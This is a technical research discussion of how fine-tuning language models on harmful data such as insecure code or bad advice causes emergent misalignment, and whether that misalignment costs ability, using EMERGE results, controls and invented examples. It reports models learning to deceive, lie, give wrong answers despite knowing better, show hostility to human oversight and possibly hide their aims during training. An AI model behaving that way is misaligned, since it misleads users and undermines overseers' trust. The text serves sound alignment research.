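Schreiber and Goldstein fix the number of examples per batch, so both runs take the same number of steps when the datasets have the same number of examples. However, the run with longer answers still trains on more tokens. Trimming or selecting answers so that their lengths are similar in both datasets would equalise both steps and tokens, although it might remove some of the content that makes the harmful data harmful.

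Even with equal steps and tokens, the two datasets may push the model by different amounts, because one is less familiar to the model or produces more consistent gradients. Researchers can match the runs on a result of training instead of on its settings, but which result they choose affects the answer. Suppose a starting model scores 80 on an ability test. After 100 steps on harmful answers, it scores 76, its loss on those answers has fallen from 1.6 to 1.0, and its KL divergence from the starting model is 0.30. The control begins with a loss of 1.1 on its harmless answers, to which the starting model already assigns fairly high probability. All runs use a constant learning rate, so checkpoints at different steps are comparable.

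| Control matched on | Steps | Training loss | KL divergence | Control's score | Generic damage | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss | 20 | 1.0 | 0.04 | 79.6 | 0.4 | 3.6 |
| Steps | 100 | 0.8 | 0.12 | 78.8 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| KL divergence | 250 | 0.7 | 0.30 | 77.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |

The total loss is 4 points in every row. Depending on the match, the excess is nearly all of it or only a quarter.

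Matching on task loss is the least suitable choice for a misaligning fine-tune and its control, because a loss of 1.0 means something different on each dataset. The control starts close to 1.0 and reaches it after very little training. Matching the *fall* in loss would instead train the control too much, since it would have to go from 1.1 to 0.5 and might manage that only by memorising its examples. Equal task loss is more useful for comparing runs on the same data, as Rofin and colleagues did with different learning rates.

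Runs matched on training steps can still differ in damage because harmful answers may move the model further from its starting point. Matching on KL divergence removes that difference but may over-correct, as described in the previous section.

An equal-KL control has practical problems too. If one pass through the harmless dataset takes 100 steps and the control needs 250, the examples must be repeated or more must be found. A higher learning rate would reach the same KL in fewer steps, but it would cause more forgetting for the same training loss, so the control would differ from the misaligning fine-tune in more than its data. Training harder can even misalign a control. Zhang and colleagues found some broad misalignment after fine-tuning on the most upvoted answers to chemistry questions from an online forum, though less than after fine-tuning on the most downvoted ones. The safest way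 to extend the run is to add new harmless examples at the original learning rate, then test the control for misalignment.

Matching by steps and matching by KL divergence each have their own bias, so the most informative design saves checkpoints of both models and reports the excess under each. A positive excess under both would be hard to attribute to training strength. EMERGE's figure of 1.5 points comes from runs with equal settings, a looser match than equal steps, and could rise or fall under either comparison.

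## Response format and subject matter

Fine-tuning teaches a model how to format its answers as well as what to put in them. A model trained only on code may start answering other questions in code, and one trained only on short advice may stop after two sentences. Either model can lose points on problems it could still solve. These lost points count as generic damage if the control learns the same habits, but they can be counted in the excess loss if the control's data has a different format.

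### One arithmetic problem and two ways to score it

For example, a problem might require the model to calculate Maya's change when she buys six $7 tickets with a $50 note. The model must show its working, then write a line such as "Answer: 8". A strict scorer searches for that line, while a lenient one takes the last number in the response.

| Response | Strict scorer | Lenient scorer |
|---|---|---|
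| 6 × 7 = 42 and 50 − 42 = 8. Answer: 8 | right | right |
| She gets $8 back. | wrong | right |
| return 50 - 6 * 7 | wrong | wrong (reads 7) |
| Six tickets cost $42. | wrong | wrong (reads 42) |
| 6 × 7 = 48 and 50 − 48 = 2. Answer: 2 | wrong | wrong |

The strict scorer gives zero to the correct sentence, the correct line of code and the response that ends in 2, although only the last contains an arithmetic mistake. Researchers who measure alignment can exclude responses in the wrong format, as Schreiber and Goldstein do with samples marked as code, but an ability test normally counts such responses as wrong.

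Domingues and colleagues limit GSM8K answers to 320 tokens, so a model that rambles may be cut off before it reaches the number. They also train each model on the token that ends its turn, so it learns when to stop. If the training answers are short, the model may skip the working and make mistakes it would have avoided by writing out the steps.

The response format of the fine-tuning data can also affect IFEval scores, because a model that has learned to be brief will break an instruction to write at least 300 words.

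ARC-Challenge is much less exposed to changes in response format because the scorer compares the probabilities of the options. Suppose the ticket problem offers A ($2), B ($8), C ($42) and D ($57), and the starting model gives them probabilities of 0.10, 0.60, 0.20 and 0.05. Training on code might shift most of the probability to tokens that begin a program and leave the options with 0.01, 0.06, 0.02 and 0.005. If the model had to write its own response, it would usually write code and score zero. But the options' probabilities all fell by the same factor, so B is still the most probable and the scorer marks the item correct.

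Fine-tuning can still affect the options unequally, for instance by making the letter A more likely. Scoring by probability also gives the model no room to write out intermediate steps, so it is a poor test of multi-step arithmetic.

### Which losses format could explain

If response format caused the losses in EMERGE, arithmetic scores should have fallen more than ARC-Challenge scores. Some datasets fit this pattern. The table shows the change in score from the starting model, in percentage points, averaged over the eight models.

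| Misaligning data | ARC-Challenge | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | −0.4 | −2.6 | −0.6 |
| Car advice | −0.2 | −3.6 | +1.8 |
| Career advice | −0.5 | −3.1 | +0.4 |
| Education advice | −0.4 | −2.8 | −0.9 |
| Financial advice | −4.1 | −4.6 | −0.8 |
| Legal advice | −10.6 | −5.6 | −0.3 |
| Medical advice | −4.4 | +1.5 | −0.2 |

A loss of 2.6 points on GSM8K is about five of the 200 problems. If each model trained on insecure code had answered five problems with a program or left out the numeric answer, that would explain the whole drop. A narrow habit, such as skipping the intermediate steps on arithmetic problems, would also fit the nearly unchanged IFEval scores.

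Response format is a poor explanation for the losses after fine-tuning on legal and medical advice. The legal-advice models lost 10.6 points on a test that required no writing, and the medical-advice models got worse on ARC-Challenge but better on GSM8K. The content of the advice, or how much the fine-tuning changed the models, is a more likely cause.

Domingues and colleagues could test for a format effect with the responses they already have, by counting how many from the misaligning fine-tunes and from the controls contain no readable final number. A test score is the product of two quantities:

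score = share of responses the scorer can read × accuracy among those responses

Suppose accuracy on readable responses is 82% in both groups, but the scorer can read 97% of the control's responses and 93% of the misaligning fine-tune's. The scores are then 79.5 and 76.3, an excess loss of 3.2 points without any difference in accuracy. Accuracy on readable responses can overstate accuracy on the full set, because long responses to hard problems are more likely to hit the token limit, and leaving them out makes the remaining problems easier than average.

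### Scores below chance

In one experiment by Zheng and colleagues, a model's score fell too far for lost knowledge alone to explain. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for one pass on MetaMathQA, a set of mathematics problems, with a learning rate of 0.00002. Its score on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, fell from 84.3% to 8.8%. Random guessing would score about 50%, and a model would need to know the right answers to choose the wrong ones 91% of the time.

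The most likely explanation is that most of its responses contained no answer that the scorer could read. If the accuracy of the readable answers was somewhere between chance and the model's earlier accuracy, only 10% to 18% of responses were readable. The model still solved 73.9% of GSM8K problems, down from 79.0%, so it could still produce readable answers to questions like those in its training data. When it was trained at a quarter of the learning rate, its BoolQ score fell only to 78.7%.

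Zheng and colleagues also trained the starting model on eight tasks in sequence. Accuracy on an earlier task sometimes dropped to zero and then recovered while the model was training on another task. The later tasks are unlikely to have retaught the skill from scratch, so much of it had probably survived. As in their experiment with invented people, a low score partly reflected trouble using an ability the model still had.

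EMERGE used milder training and found nothing close to these collapses. Still, an effect that can remove 75 points under harsh training could plausibly remove two or three under milder training.

### Changing the format of the training data

Li and colleagues tested whether format affects emergent misalignment by rewriting three datasets. They turned bad medical advice and unpopular aesthetic preferences into code, and insecure code into conversational advice. For example, a stated liking for out-of-tune recorder solos became a Python function that returns the same sentence. For every model and dataset they tested, misalignment was lower after training on the rewritten data, by 52.5% on average. This is presumably a relative fall, for instance from 20% of answers to 9.5%.

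Part of the fall may come from the rewriting itself. Li and colleagues say in their introduction that advice causes more misalignment than code because it is closer to the evaluation questions. If that were the whole explanation, turning insecure code into advice should have raised misalignment, yet they report drops in both directions. The rewriting also changed some of the content. In the original insecure-code example, the assistant doesn't mention the unescaped dot, but in the advice version it says that the dot is fine and that fixing it would be "unnecessary fussiness", which at least tells the user that the flaw exists.

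The coherence filter could also exaggerate the effect, because the rate falls if training on code makes more answers incoherent.

Measurements of the models' internal activity give further evidence that format matters. For each fine-tuned model, Li and colleagues extracted a "misalignment direction", a pattern of internal activity that can be added to or removed from the model to change how often it misbehaves. They compared these directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. In Qwen2.5-32B, the similarity between bad medical advice and aesthetic preferences, both in conversational form, averaged 0.80. The similarity between bad medical advice and its code version was only 0.46. Sharing a format therefore mattered more here than sharing content.

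The reported misalignment rate also depends heavily on response format, according to Domingues and colleagues, who cite *The Devil in the Details* (Dickson, 2025), a study of format and coherence in open-weight models. For example, the GPT-4o models described earlier gave almost no misaligned answers until the prompt told them to write their answers as Python strings.

These results concern misalignment, and a format that halves misalignment might not halve a capability loss. Still, they make it risky to compare capability losses between datasets in different formats. If insecure code reduces ability less than bad legal advice does, it could be because insecure code is less harmful or because training on code carries over less to ordinary questions. Training on good and bad versions of the same material, each written both as advice and as code, would separate the two explanations. If the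 gap in ability between the good and bad versions were similar in both formats, format would be an unlikely cause.

### When training on code raises scores

The subject matter of fine-tuning data can also raise a model's ability. Zheng and colleagues trained three instruction-tuned models on about 110,000 harmless coding examples and tested them on general knowledge, reasoning, trivia, reading and common sense. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average score rose from 68.89 to 71.47.

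| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Before training | Learning rate 0.000005 | Learning rate 0.00002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 68.28 | 68.08 | 65.34 |
| BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) | 52.87 | 66.50 | 58.64 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 64.78 | 64.91 | 63.42 |
| BoolQ (reading) | 84.34 | 85.08 | 85.47 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 74.19 | 72.80 | 70.56 |
| Average | 68.89 | 71.47 | 68.69 |

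All of the improvement in the average comes from BBH, since the other four scores fell by about 0.2 points on average. Some of the BBH gain may be due to format. Llama started 12 to 13 points behind the other two models on BBH but was not consistently behind on the other tests, so the scorer may have failed to read some of its correct answers.

At the higher learning rate, the average hardly differs from the starting value because a 5.8-point gain on BBH largely offset losses of about 3 points on MMLU and 4 on HellaSwag.

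Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gained 2.0 points at the lower learning rate and improved on four of the five tests. The Mistral model gained 0.7 points. The published table appears to show a 1.1-point loss because it misprints the starting average as 73.75, when the five scores beside it average 71.97.

Training on harmless mathematics data had mixed effects even at the lower learning rate. Llama's general average fell by 4.7 points and Mistral's by 14.6, while Qwen's rose by 0.4. We therefore can't infer the generic damage in one model from a control result in another.

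Both the secure-code control and the insecure-code model may benefit from coding practice, since both are trained on programs. Suppose the practice adds 2 points to each model's score and the insecure content subtracts 2. The insecure-code model then scores the same as the starting model, so comparing the two shows no loss. Comparing it with the control, which scores 2 points higher, reveals the excess loss.

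The small drop reported in the original insecure-code experiment could hide an excess in this way. But the insecure dataset has only 6,000 examples, about a twentieth of the number Zheng and colleagues used, so any benefit from practice was probably smaller.

### Which controls remove the format explanation

If a model is fine-tuned on insecure code, a control model fine-tuned on secure code largely removes differences in format and subject matter, because both models learn to answer with programs and practice coding. For a model trained on harmful advice, a control trained on aligned answers to the same prompts does the same, as long as those answers match the harmful ones in length and layout. If sound advice comes with caveats and bad advice is a single confident sentence, the two models learn to write answers of different lengths, and that alone could affect their arithmetic scores.

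The educational dataset has the same answers as the insecure-code dataset, but its prompts differ, so response format could still explain part of the difference between the models. A model trained on the educational dataset might learn to write code mainly in response to explicit requests for vulnerable code. The insecure-code model's training data contains no such requests, so that model might answer a wider range of questions with code, including arithmetic problems. Researchers could test this by counting how often each model answers ordinary questions with code.

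Odd but harmless conversational data does not control for format when the model was trained on code. It is a better match for a model trained on advice, provided its answers are about as long as those in the advice data.

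## Lost ability or learned wrong answers

A fine-tuned model can score lower because it can no longer work out the right answer, or because it has learned to give a wrong one. Only the first is a loss of ability. Learned wrong answers can still add to the excess loss, because the control model trains on sound answers and doesn't learn to give wrong ones.

Let *a* be the share of test questions that a model can work out, and *w* the share of those that it answers wrongly anyway. Ignoring lucky guesses,

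score = *a* × (1 − *w*)

Suppose the starting model scores 80% and *w* is zero. If the score falls to 60% after fine-tuning, we can't tell from the score alone whether *a* dropped to 60% or stayed at 80% while *w* rose to 25%.

The difference matters because a rise in *w* doesn't support the argument that training removes misaligned dispositions because they use up computation. A model that already has the right answer could recover the lost points by giving it, and a model that was hiding its aims during training would presumably do so.

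The pattern of mistakes can help distinguish a habit of answering wrongly from a loss of ability. The habit should affect easy and hard problems in proportion, while a loss of ability should mostly affect the hard ones. In this invented example, both produce the same average score.

| Model | Easy problems | Hard problems | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 96% | 60% | 78% |
| Gives wrong answers to a quarter of what it can solve | 72% | 45% | 58.5% |
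| Has lost ability | 90% | 27% | 58.5% |

The eight starting models in EMERGE all answered the same 200 arithmetic problems. Domingues and colleagues could therefore rank the problems by how many of these models solved them, then see where in that ranking the fine-tuned models fail.

### Wrong maths and wrong legal advice

Four of the EMERGE datasets show how differently training on false answers can affect the scores. Each figure is the change from the starting model, in percentage points, averaged over the eight models.

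| Misaligning data | ARC-Challenge | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong maths | −0.3 | −22.6 | +0.7 |
| Wrong science advice | −1.9 | −3.7 | −3.6 |
| Invented facts | −0.2 | +1.5 | +0.8 |
| Wrong legal advice | −10.6 | −5.6 | −0.3 |

The maths dataset has about 8,000 examples with wrong answers. After training on it, the average model solved about 45 fewer of the 200 GSM8K problems, while the other two scores were almost unchanged. This looks like learned wrong answers, because the models were trained to make the kind of mistake that lowers a GSM8K score. If they could solve 85% of the problems beforehand, a *w* of 27% would explain the whole drop. The trained models also gave no misaligned answers to the eight standard questions, although Domingues and colleagues measured more deception in them on the larger benchmark.

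The pattern doesn't prove that the models can still do arithmetic. ARC-Challenge and IFEval require little multi-step calculation, so a model that could no longer do it could produce the same three numbers. Training on thousands of faulty solutions might also teach a faulty method, such as adding where the problem calls for multiplication. A model trained this way would answer wrongly because it used the wrong method, not because it had worked out the right answer and withheld it, and the correct method may still be recoverable.

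Wrong science advice had a much smaller effect on the science test, at 1.9 points. The test format may partly explain this. GSM8K requires written solutions to maths problems, much like the maths training data, while ARC-Challenge is scored by comparing the probabilities of the answer options, and the science training data consists of written advice. The advice may also have contradicted few of the facts the test covers. Training on invented facts lowered the ARC-Challenge score by only 0.2 points and slightly raised the other two, so a model can learn to write falsehoods with almost no loss on ability tests.

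The 10.6-point drop after training on wrong legal advice is harder to explain, because the test matches the training data in neither subject nor form. False beliefs about law would not make a model choose wrong answers about plants or planets. The models may have learned a broader preference for wrong answers, forgotten some science, or started to favour one option letter, and the three scores are not enough to tell which of these happened. It is also unclear whether the advice had to be wrong to lower the scores. Sound legal advice might have lowered them too, and the controls' scores on each test are unpublished.

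The average may also hide a collapse in one or two models. A 10.6-point average drop across eight models totals about 85 points, so two models losing about 42 points each could account for all of it. Individual scores would help distinguish lost knowledge from learned wrong answers. With four options per question, a model that had lost all its knowledge would score about 25%. A score well below that would mean the model still knew enough to avoid the right option. Unreadable responses probably caused the collapse in Llama's BoolQ score, but they couldn't cause a low score here because the scorer uses only the options' probabilities.

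### Why TruthfulQA is not a pure ability test

Dubiński and colleagues report that the original insecure-code models had a TruthfulQA accuracy of 47.4%, which they describe as a loss of truthfulness. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment and got 63.5%, 16 points higher, so the score seems to depend heavily on the details of training and testing.

Even a stable score would not measure ability alone. A TruthfulQA question might be about what happens to someone who swallows watermelon seeds. To answer correctly, a model must have learned that the seeds pass through the body, and it must also give that answer instead of the familiar story about a plant growing in the stomach. Emergent misalignment includes lying, so it can directly raise *w* on this test. Counting the resulting drop in score as a capability cost of misalignment would mean counting the misalignment itself.

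Domingues and colleagues classify TruthfulQA as a test of hallucination, one of their eight misaligned behaviours. Their misaligning fine-tunes had an average shift (the rise as a share of the largest possible rise) of 0.30 on TruthfulQA and 0.26 on a set of ordinary knowledge questions. The controls' shift on hallucination as a whole was only 0.03.

If lost knowledge were the main cause, the ARC-Challenge score should have fallen by a similar proportion, but it fell by only 2.3 points on average. The comparison is rough because the questions differ, and because a judge marked written answers on one test while a program compared option probabilities on the other. Still, it suggests that the models gave many false answers despite having the knowledge to answer correctly.

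Putting the fact in the prompt rules out forgetting more directly, because the model doesn't have to recall it from training. In one part of EMERGE's deception test, the prompt states a fact and then pressures the model to deny it. The misaligning fine-tunes had an average shift of 0.40 on these prompts, while the controls became less deceptive overall. A badly damaged model might still deny the fact because it fails to use the prompt properly.

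Another EMERGE test puts a correct answer in the prompt and has the user object, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The shift was only 0.005, so on average the misaligning fine-tunes backed down about as often as the starting models. They had learned to state falsehoods in some situations, but not to abandon a correct answer whenever a user questioned it.

### Retraining on harmless data

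To find out whether an ability has survived, researchers need to lower *w* without raising *a*. One way is to retrain the model on harmless data that doesn't contain the test answers. If the score recovers, the model must have kept the knowledge or skill it needed.

The clearest example is Zheng and colleagues' experiment with invented people, where retraining on half of the old questions restored accuracy on the other half. This is strong evidence that the facts had survived, especially because the recovered answers had to match exactly, while the earlier accuracy measure counted only the first token.

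The retraining was not brief, though, because the old questions covered 100,000 people and even half of the questions made a large dataset. Zheng and colleagues also showed that ten examples could restore a model's refusals, but refusing is a simple habit, so this is weak evidence of how quickly a model would regain arithmetic.

The weight analysis suggests why recovery was possible. The first 150 training steps on the new people changed the weights in nearly the same directions as the earlier question-answering training. Those steps seem to have undone what the earlier training taught the model about how to answer, while leaving the facts in place. Because all the data was harmless, the result shows that an apparent loss can be reversible, but it doesn't show whether the loss after a misaligning fine-tune is reversible too.

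A model trained on insecure code has also regained a normal score, but only on TruthfulQA. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations, after which its accuracy was not meaningfully below the original GPT-4o's. The conversations outnumbered the 6,000 insecure-code examples and contained honest answers, so they may simply have trained the model to be truthful again. Scores after 100 or 1,000 conversations would be more informative, because so few could hardly reteach a wide range of facts.

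To apply this test to the excess loss, researchers would also have to retrain the starting model and the control. The scores below are invented.

| Model | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 80 | 81 |
| Matched benign control | 79 | 80.5 |
| Misaligning fine-tune | 75 | 80 |

Retraining raises the misaligning fine-tune's score by 5 points, back to the starting model's original score. It also improves the other two models, so some of this gain is unrelated to the earlier damage and the recovery is only partial. The excess loss falls from 4 points to 0.5, a reduction of seven eighths.

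The interpretation of a recovered score depends on the retraining data. Correct maths solutions could reteach arithmetic, so the data should cover other subjects. Ordinary conversations might fix the format of the answers as well as their content, so the recovered points might have been lost to bad formatting rather than learned wrong answers. If the score doesn't recover, the ability may be gone, or the retraining may have been too short or too different from the test to change the habit of answering wrongly.

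### Repair without changing the fine-tuned weights

*HyperRepair* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recovers general abilities without retraining the model. It adds a network, about 0.13% of the original model's size, that uses the fine-tuned model's internal activity to correct its final internal state just before the model chooses a token. A gate turns the correction on for general prompts and off for prompts from the fine-tuning task.

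The method first trains a separate repair network for each of several fine-tuned models, using general questions with correct answers. It then trains another network to generate a repair for a new model, given only how that model's activity on 150 general prompts differs from the original model's.

For six fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the repaired models reached 93.4% of the original models' average score on 15 general benchmarks. The share of the loss that repair recovered also depends on how far fine-tuning had lowered the score. If the original model scored 60, the repaired model would score about 56. Repair would have recovered 60% of the loss if fine-tuning had lowered the score to 50, but only 12% if it had lowered it to 55.5.

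All the fine-tuning tasks, including classification and code summarisation, were harmless. The repair was also trained on correct answers to general questions, so it may add some skill. But with about 10 million parameters, it probably can't hold much general knowledge, so most of the recovered ability was probably still in the fine-tuned model.

The method would be useful for misaligning fine-tunes because it can preserve the trained behaviour. The repaired models kept 99.5% of their average score on the fine-tuning tasks. If a similar repair restored a misaligned model's arithmetic but it still gave harmful answers to ordinary questions, its misalignment would not depend on the loss of ability. The repair would have to restore more ability in the misaligning fine-tune than in its control, or it might only be removing generic damage.

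### Prompting for correct answers

An easier test is to add an instruction such as "Give the correct answer" and run the benchmark again. The instruction doesn't change the weights and contains no arithmetic, so a higher score would come from abilities the model already had. The starting model and the control must get the same instruction, because it may help them too.

The test is informative only if the score rises, because a model trained on thousands of wrong solutions may keep giving them regardless of the prompt. An instruction can even bring out the behaviour it is meant to prevent. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to take on Hitler's persona under a system prompt instructing it to adopt unexpected characters when role-playing. Some of the resulting models also claimed to be Hitler when instructed never to adopt unexpected characters. They seem to have responded more to the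 prompt's wording than to its meaning.

In another experiment, they created training data that would suit this test well. They told GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B to answer trivia questions with obvious falsehoods, removed answers that were accidentally correct, and fine-tuned both models on 6,000 of the remaining answers. They then tested the models under several prompts, one of which described a model that gives correct answers to trivia questions.

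But the test used the standard misalignment questions, so it doesn't show whether that prompt restored the models' trivia accuracy. Measuring that accuracy would be simple, and the starting models' scores would show how much they knew before training. The fine-tuning used a system prompt that told the models to lie about trivia, so the result might not apply to models that learned to give wrong answers without such an instruction.

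### Option probabilities and written answers

Researchers can also have a model write an answer to a question, then compare the probabilities it assigns to the right answer and several wrong ones. If it writes a wrong answer but gives the right one the highest probability, it has kept the knowledge. It could have learned to give wrong answers or failed to follow the answer format, and reading the response would usually show which.

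If the right option also loses probability, the result is ambiguous, because fine-tuning on wrong answers lowers the probability of right ones whether or not the model can still work them out.

EMERGE doesn't provide this comparison, because it tests each subject in only one form. The software includes three probability-based evaluation modes, which Domingues and colleagues did not use in their experiments. One gives the model the start of a response and compares the first tokens of two possible continuations. For arithmetic, the start could be a correct solution up to the final number. A model that then gives the right number a higher probability can still finish the calculation, but this doesn't show that it could have found the steps itself. Ending the supplied text before the difficult step would test more of the skill.

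### Removing the misaligned behaviour inside the model

The most direct way to test whether misalignment lowers a score is to suppress the misaligned behaviour and see whether the score rises. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, partly suppressed this behaviour in three fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which they had trained on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. Their control was a fourth model trained on sound medical advice.

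They worked with attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens. They had one aligned and one misaligned response to each of 50 questions, and averaged the difference in the model's internal activity between the two to get a misalignment direction. They then copied the output of one head at a time from the fine-tuned model into the starting model and measured how far this moved the starting model's activity in that direction. For each fine-tuned model, they chose the five of the 368 heads with the largest effect.

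Haseeb and Tahir replaced the outputs of these five heads with the starting model's while the fine-tuned models wrote their answers. They also tested the models on 30 elementary multiple-choice maths questions.

| Training data | Misaligned answers, before → after | Maths questions correct, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful medical advice | 38.9% → 22.9% | 22 → 21 |
| Risky financial advice | 50.7% → 12.5% | 20 → 21 |
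| Dangerous sports advice | 41.7% → 11.1% | 22 → 22 |
| Sound medical advice (control) | not measured on these prompts | 25 → 24 |

Disturbing the models does not fully explain the fall in misalignment. Replacing the chosen heads did not make the answers less coherent, and replacing random heads from the same layers left the average misalignment rates at 33.5%, 55.3% and 42.6%. These rates come from only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each.

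The maths scores hardly moved, but 30 questions are far too few to tell whether the misaligned behaviour was lowering them. Each question is worth 3.3 points, so an excess loss the size of the EMERGE average would amount to less than half a question. If three answers changed between right and wrong in the medical model, the 95% margin for its change in score would be about 11 points either way, wide enough to include a sizeable recovery or a further loss.

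Haseeb and Tahir also point out that the correct option is C for 20 of the questions and B for the other ten, so a model that always chose C would get 20 right, as many as the finance model did before the replacement. They give no score for the starting model, so it is unclear whether fine-tuning had caused any loss that could be recovered.

Their check includes a misaligning fine-tune and a benign control on the same subject, so it is a small recovery test of the excess loss. The control got three more questions right than the harmful-advice model both before and after the heads were replaced, so the measured excess loss stayed at 10 points when misalignment fell. This gap could easily be due to chance. Even if the two models differed on only three questions, which is the most favourable case for a real difference, a gap this large would arise by chance a quarter of the time.

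A larger version would need thousands of questions to detect a difference of 1.5 points, as calculated earlier. It should also measure ability after replacing random heads, because restoring any of the starting model's outputs partly undoes the fine-tuning and might bring back forgotten skills without affecting misalignment. Only a recovery that was larger with the chosen heads than with random ones, and larger in the misaligning fine-tune than in the control, would suggest that the misaligned behaviour itself had been lowering the score.

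## Whether capability loss and misalignment rise together

Another way to look for a capability cost of misalignment is to compare many fine-tuned models. If misalignment itself lowers capability, then among models trained equally strongly, the more misaligned ones should have lost more capability. The EMERGE results show only a weak relation between misalignment and capability loss, and they don't hold training strength fixed.

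### Three causal accounts

Misaligned behaviour may lower a model's scores, for instance because the model has learned to give wrong answers. Capability loss may also make a model appear misaligned. A model that has forgotten how two drugs interact may recommend a dangerous combination, and a judge that sees only the recommendation may mark it as misaligned. Or stronger training may impair both arithmetic and good conduct without either affecting the other.

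Under any of these accounts, capability loss and misalignment should rise together across a mixed set of models, so a raw correlation can't distinguish between the accounts, though more controlled comparisons could.

| Account | Among runs of equal training strength | If researchers suppress the misaligned behaviour | If researchers restore the lost ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment lowers scores | More misaligned models score lower | Scores rise | Misalignment stays |
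| Lost ability looks like misalignment | Less able models give more answers judged misaligned | Scores stay low | Misalignment falls |
| Stronger training causes both | No relation remains | Scores stay low | Misalignment stays |

If lost ability is the cause, some behaviours should also change more than others. Ignorance can inflate the apparent rates of hallucination, deception, sycophancy and discrimination, which Domingues and colleagues score against a reference. For the other four behaviours, the judge decides whether the answer is harmful. Forgetting some science shouldn't make a model hostile to human oversight, and it should make the model worse at giving useful advice on chemical weapons.

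The misaligning fine-tunes shifted the four behaviours with a reference by an average of 0.26 and the other four by 0.17. Hostility to humans rose by 0.23, from a starting rate below 1% in every model. Lost ability may therefore inflate the shifts in the first group, but it is a poor explanation for those in the second.

### The correlations in EMERGE

Domingues and colleagues correlated each fine-tune's capability change with its shift in the four behaviours that have a reference. A negative correlation means that models that lost more ability also tended to become more misaligned.

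| Behaviour | Correlation with capability change | Share of variation accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | −0.27 | 7% |
| Deception | −0.16 | 3% |
| Sycophancy | −0.07 | 0.5% |
| Discrimination | −0.04 | 0.2% |

The paper concludes that lost ability explains little of the shifts. The same correlations also bear on whether misalignment reduces ability, since a correlation doesn't show which variable affects the other. With about 100 independent fine-tunes, a correlation would need to be about 0.2 in size to be statistically significant. Only the correlation for hallucination is that large, and the real threshold is higher because the fine-tunes aren't fully independent, as each starting model appears up to thirteen times.

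Hallucination is also the behaviour that lost knowledge affects most directly, so its correlation fits the second account at least as well as the first. The paper doesn't report correlations for the other four behaviours, which would be more useful because lost knowledge is less likely to cause those behaviours.

Capability loss and misalignment can also be strongly correlated within each model but only weakly correlated when models and datasets are pooled. In this invented example, one model is easy to misalign but keeps its abilities well, and the other is the reverse.

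| Dataset | Sturdy model: shift | Sturdy model: points lost | Fragile model: shift | Fragile model: points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.4 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Medium | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Strong | 0.6 | 2 | 0.3 | 3 |

Within each model, capability loss rises by one point for every extra 0.1 of misalignment, a perfect correlation. Across all six runs, the correlation is −0.05 because the model that becomes less misaligned loses more capability.

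Measurement error weakens correlations further:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Reliability is the share of a measure's variation that is not noise. If it were 0.9 for the behaviour shift and 0.5 for the capability change, a true correlation of −0.40 would appear as −0.27. The 0.5 is a guess, but a low value is plausible because the ability tests contain so few questions.

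The 104 misaligning fine-tunes would support a better analysis. One could fit

points lost = model effect + dataset effect + *k* × shift + error

where the first two terms absorb how fragile each model is and how damaging each dataset is on average. The estimate of *k* then comes from cases where a particular dataset misaligned a particular model unusually strongly. It still wouldn't show causation, since that dataset may also have moved that model unusually far from its starting point.

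### Models and datasets that break the pattern

Averages over the thirteen datasets show that capability loss and misalignment are loosely connected. Changes in capability and coherence are in percentage points, where coherence is the share of answers that pass the coherence filter.

| Starting model | Average misalignment shift | Capability change | Coherence change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
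| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |

Ministral has both the most misalignment and the largest capability loss, which fits the idea that the two rise together. Domingues and colleagues flag any model that loses more than 5 points as a possible case of capability loss being mistaken for misalignment, and they accept that this may explain part of Ministral's shift. It probably doesn't explain most of the shift, because Ministral also shifted by 0.46 on hostility to humans and 0.64 on abusive content.

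The most informative comparison is between the two Gemma models, which come from the same family and release. Their misalignment shifts are statistically indistinguishable, but their capability changes differ by 7.2 points. Llama-3.3-70B became more misaligned than either and lost less than a third as much ability as the smaller Gemma. These results would be hard to explain if a given amount of misalignment always caused the same loss of ability. Misalignment could still cause a loss that depends on the model, and a small model may have less capacity to spare.

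Across all eight models, the correlation between average shift and average capability change is −0.66, but it weakens to −0.24 without Ministral. The capability changes are total losses, which include any damage that harmless training would also cause. If harmless training also damaged Gemma-3-4B, its excess loss would be smaller than its total loss, and the contrast with the larger Gemma model would be weaker.

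Capability loss wasn't proportional to misalignment across the datasets either. Training on flattering answers and invented facts shifted the models toward misalignment by 0.33 and 0.31 on average, more than twice as much as training on wrong financial advice. Yet over the three ability tests, the models gained about 1 point after the first two and lost 3.2 after the financial advice. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference in misalignment, because the averages for the first two datasets leave out three behaviours, including the two that usually shift least.

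Training on insecure code can also make a model less truthful without causing detectable broad misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein found this in at least six of the 13 runs that reduced truthfulness.

### What happens to incoherent answers

Qwen3-8B had the largest drop in coherence but no loss of capability, so the two measures must capture different things. The coherence judge scores free-form answers of up to 600 tokens, sampled at a temperature that sometimes selects unlikely tokens, and one odd token can make the rest of an answer incoherent. ARC-Challenge involves no writing. Fine-tuning could make rambling more common without removing the knowledge or skill that the capability tests require.

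The more misaligned models tended to lose more coherence, with a correlation of 0.73 across all eight models. Much of this correlation comes from Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, which changed little on either measure; without them it is 0.39. This is roughly what one would expect if training simply changes some models more than others.

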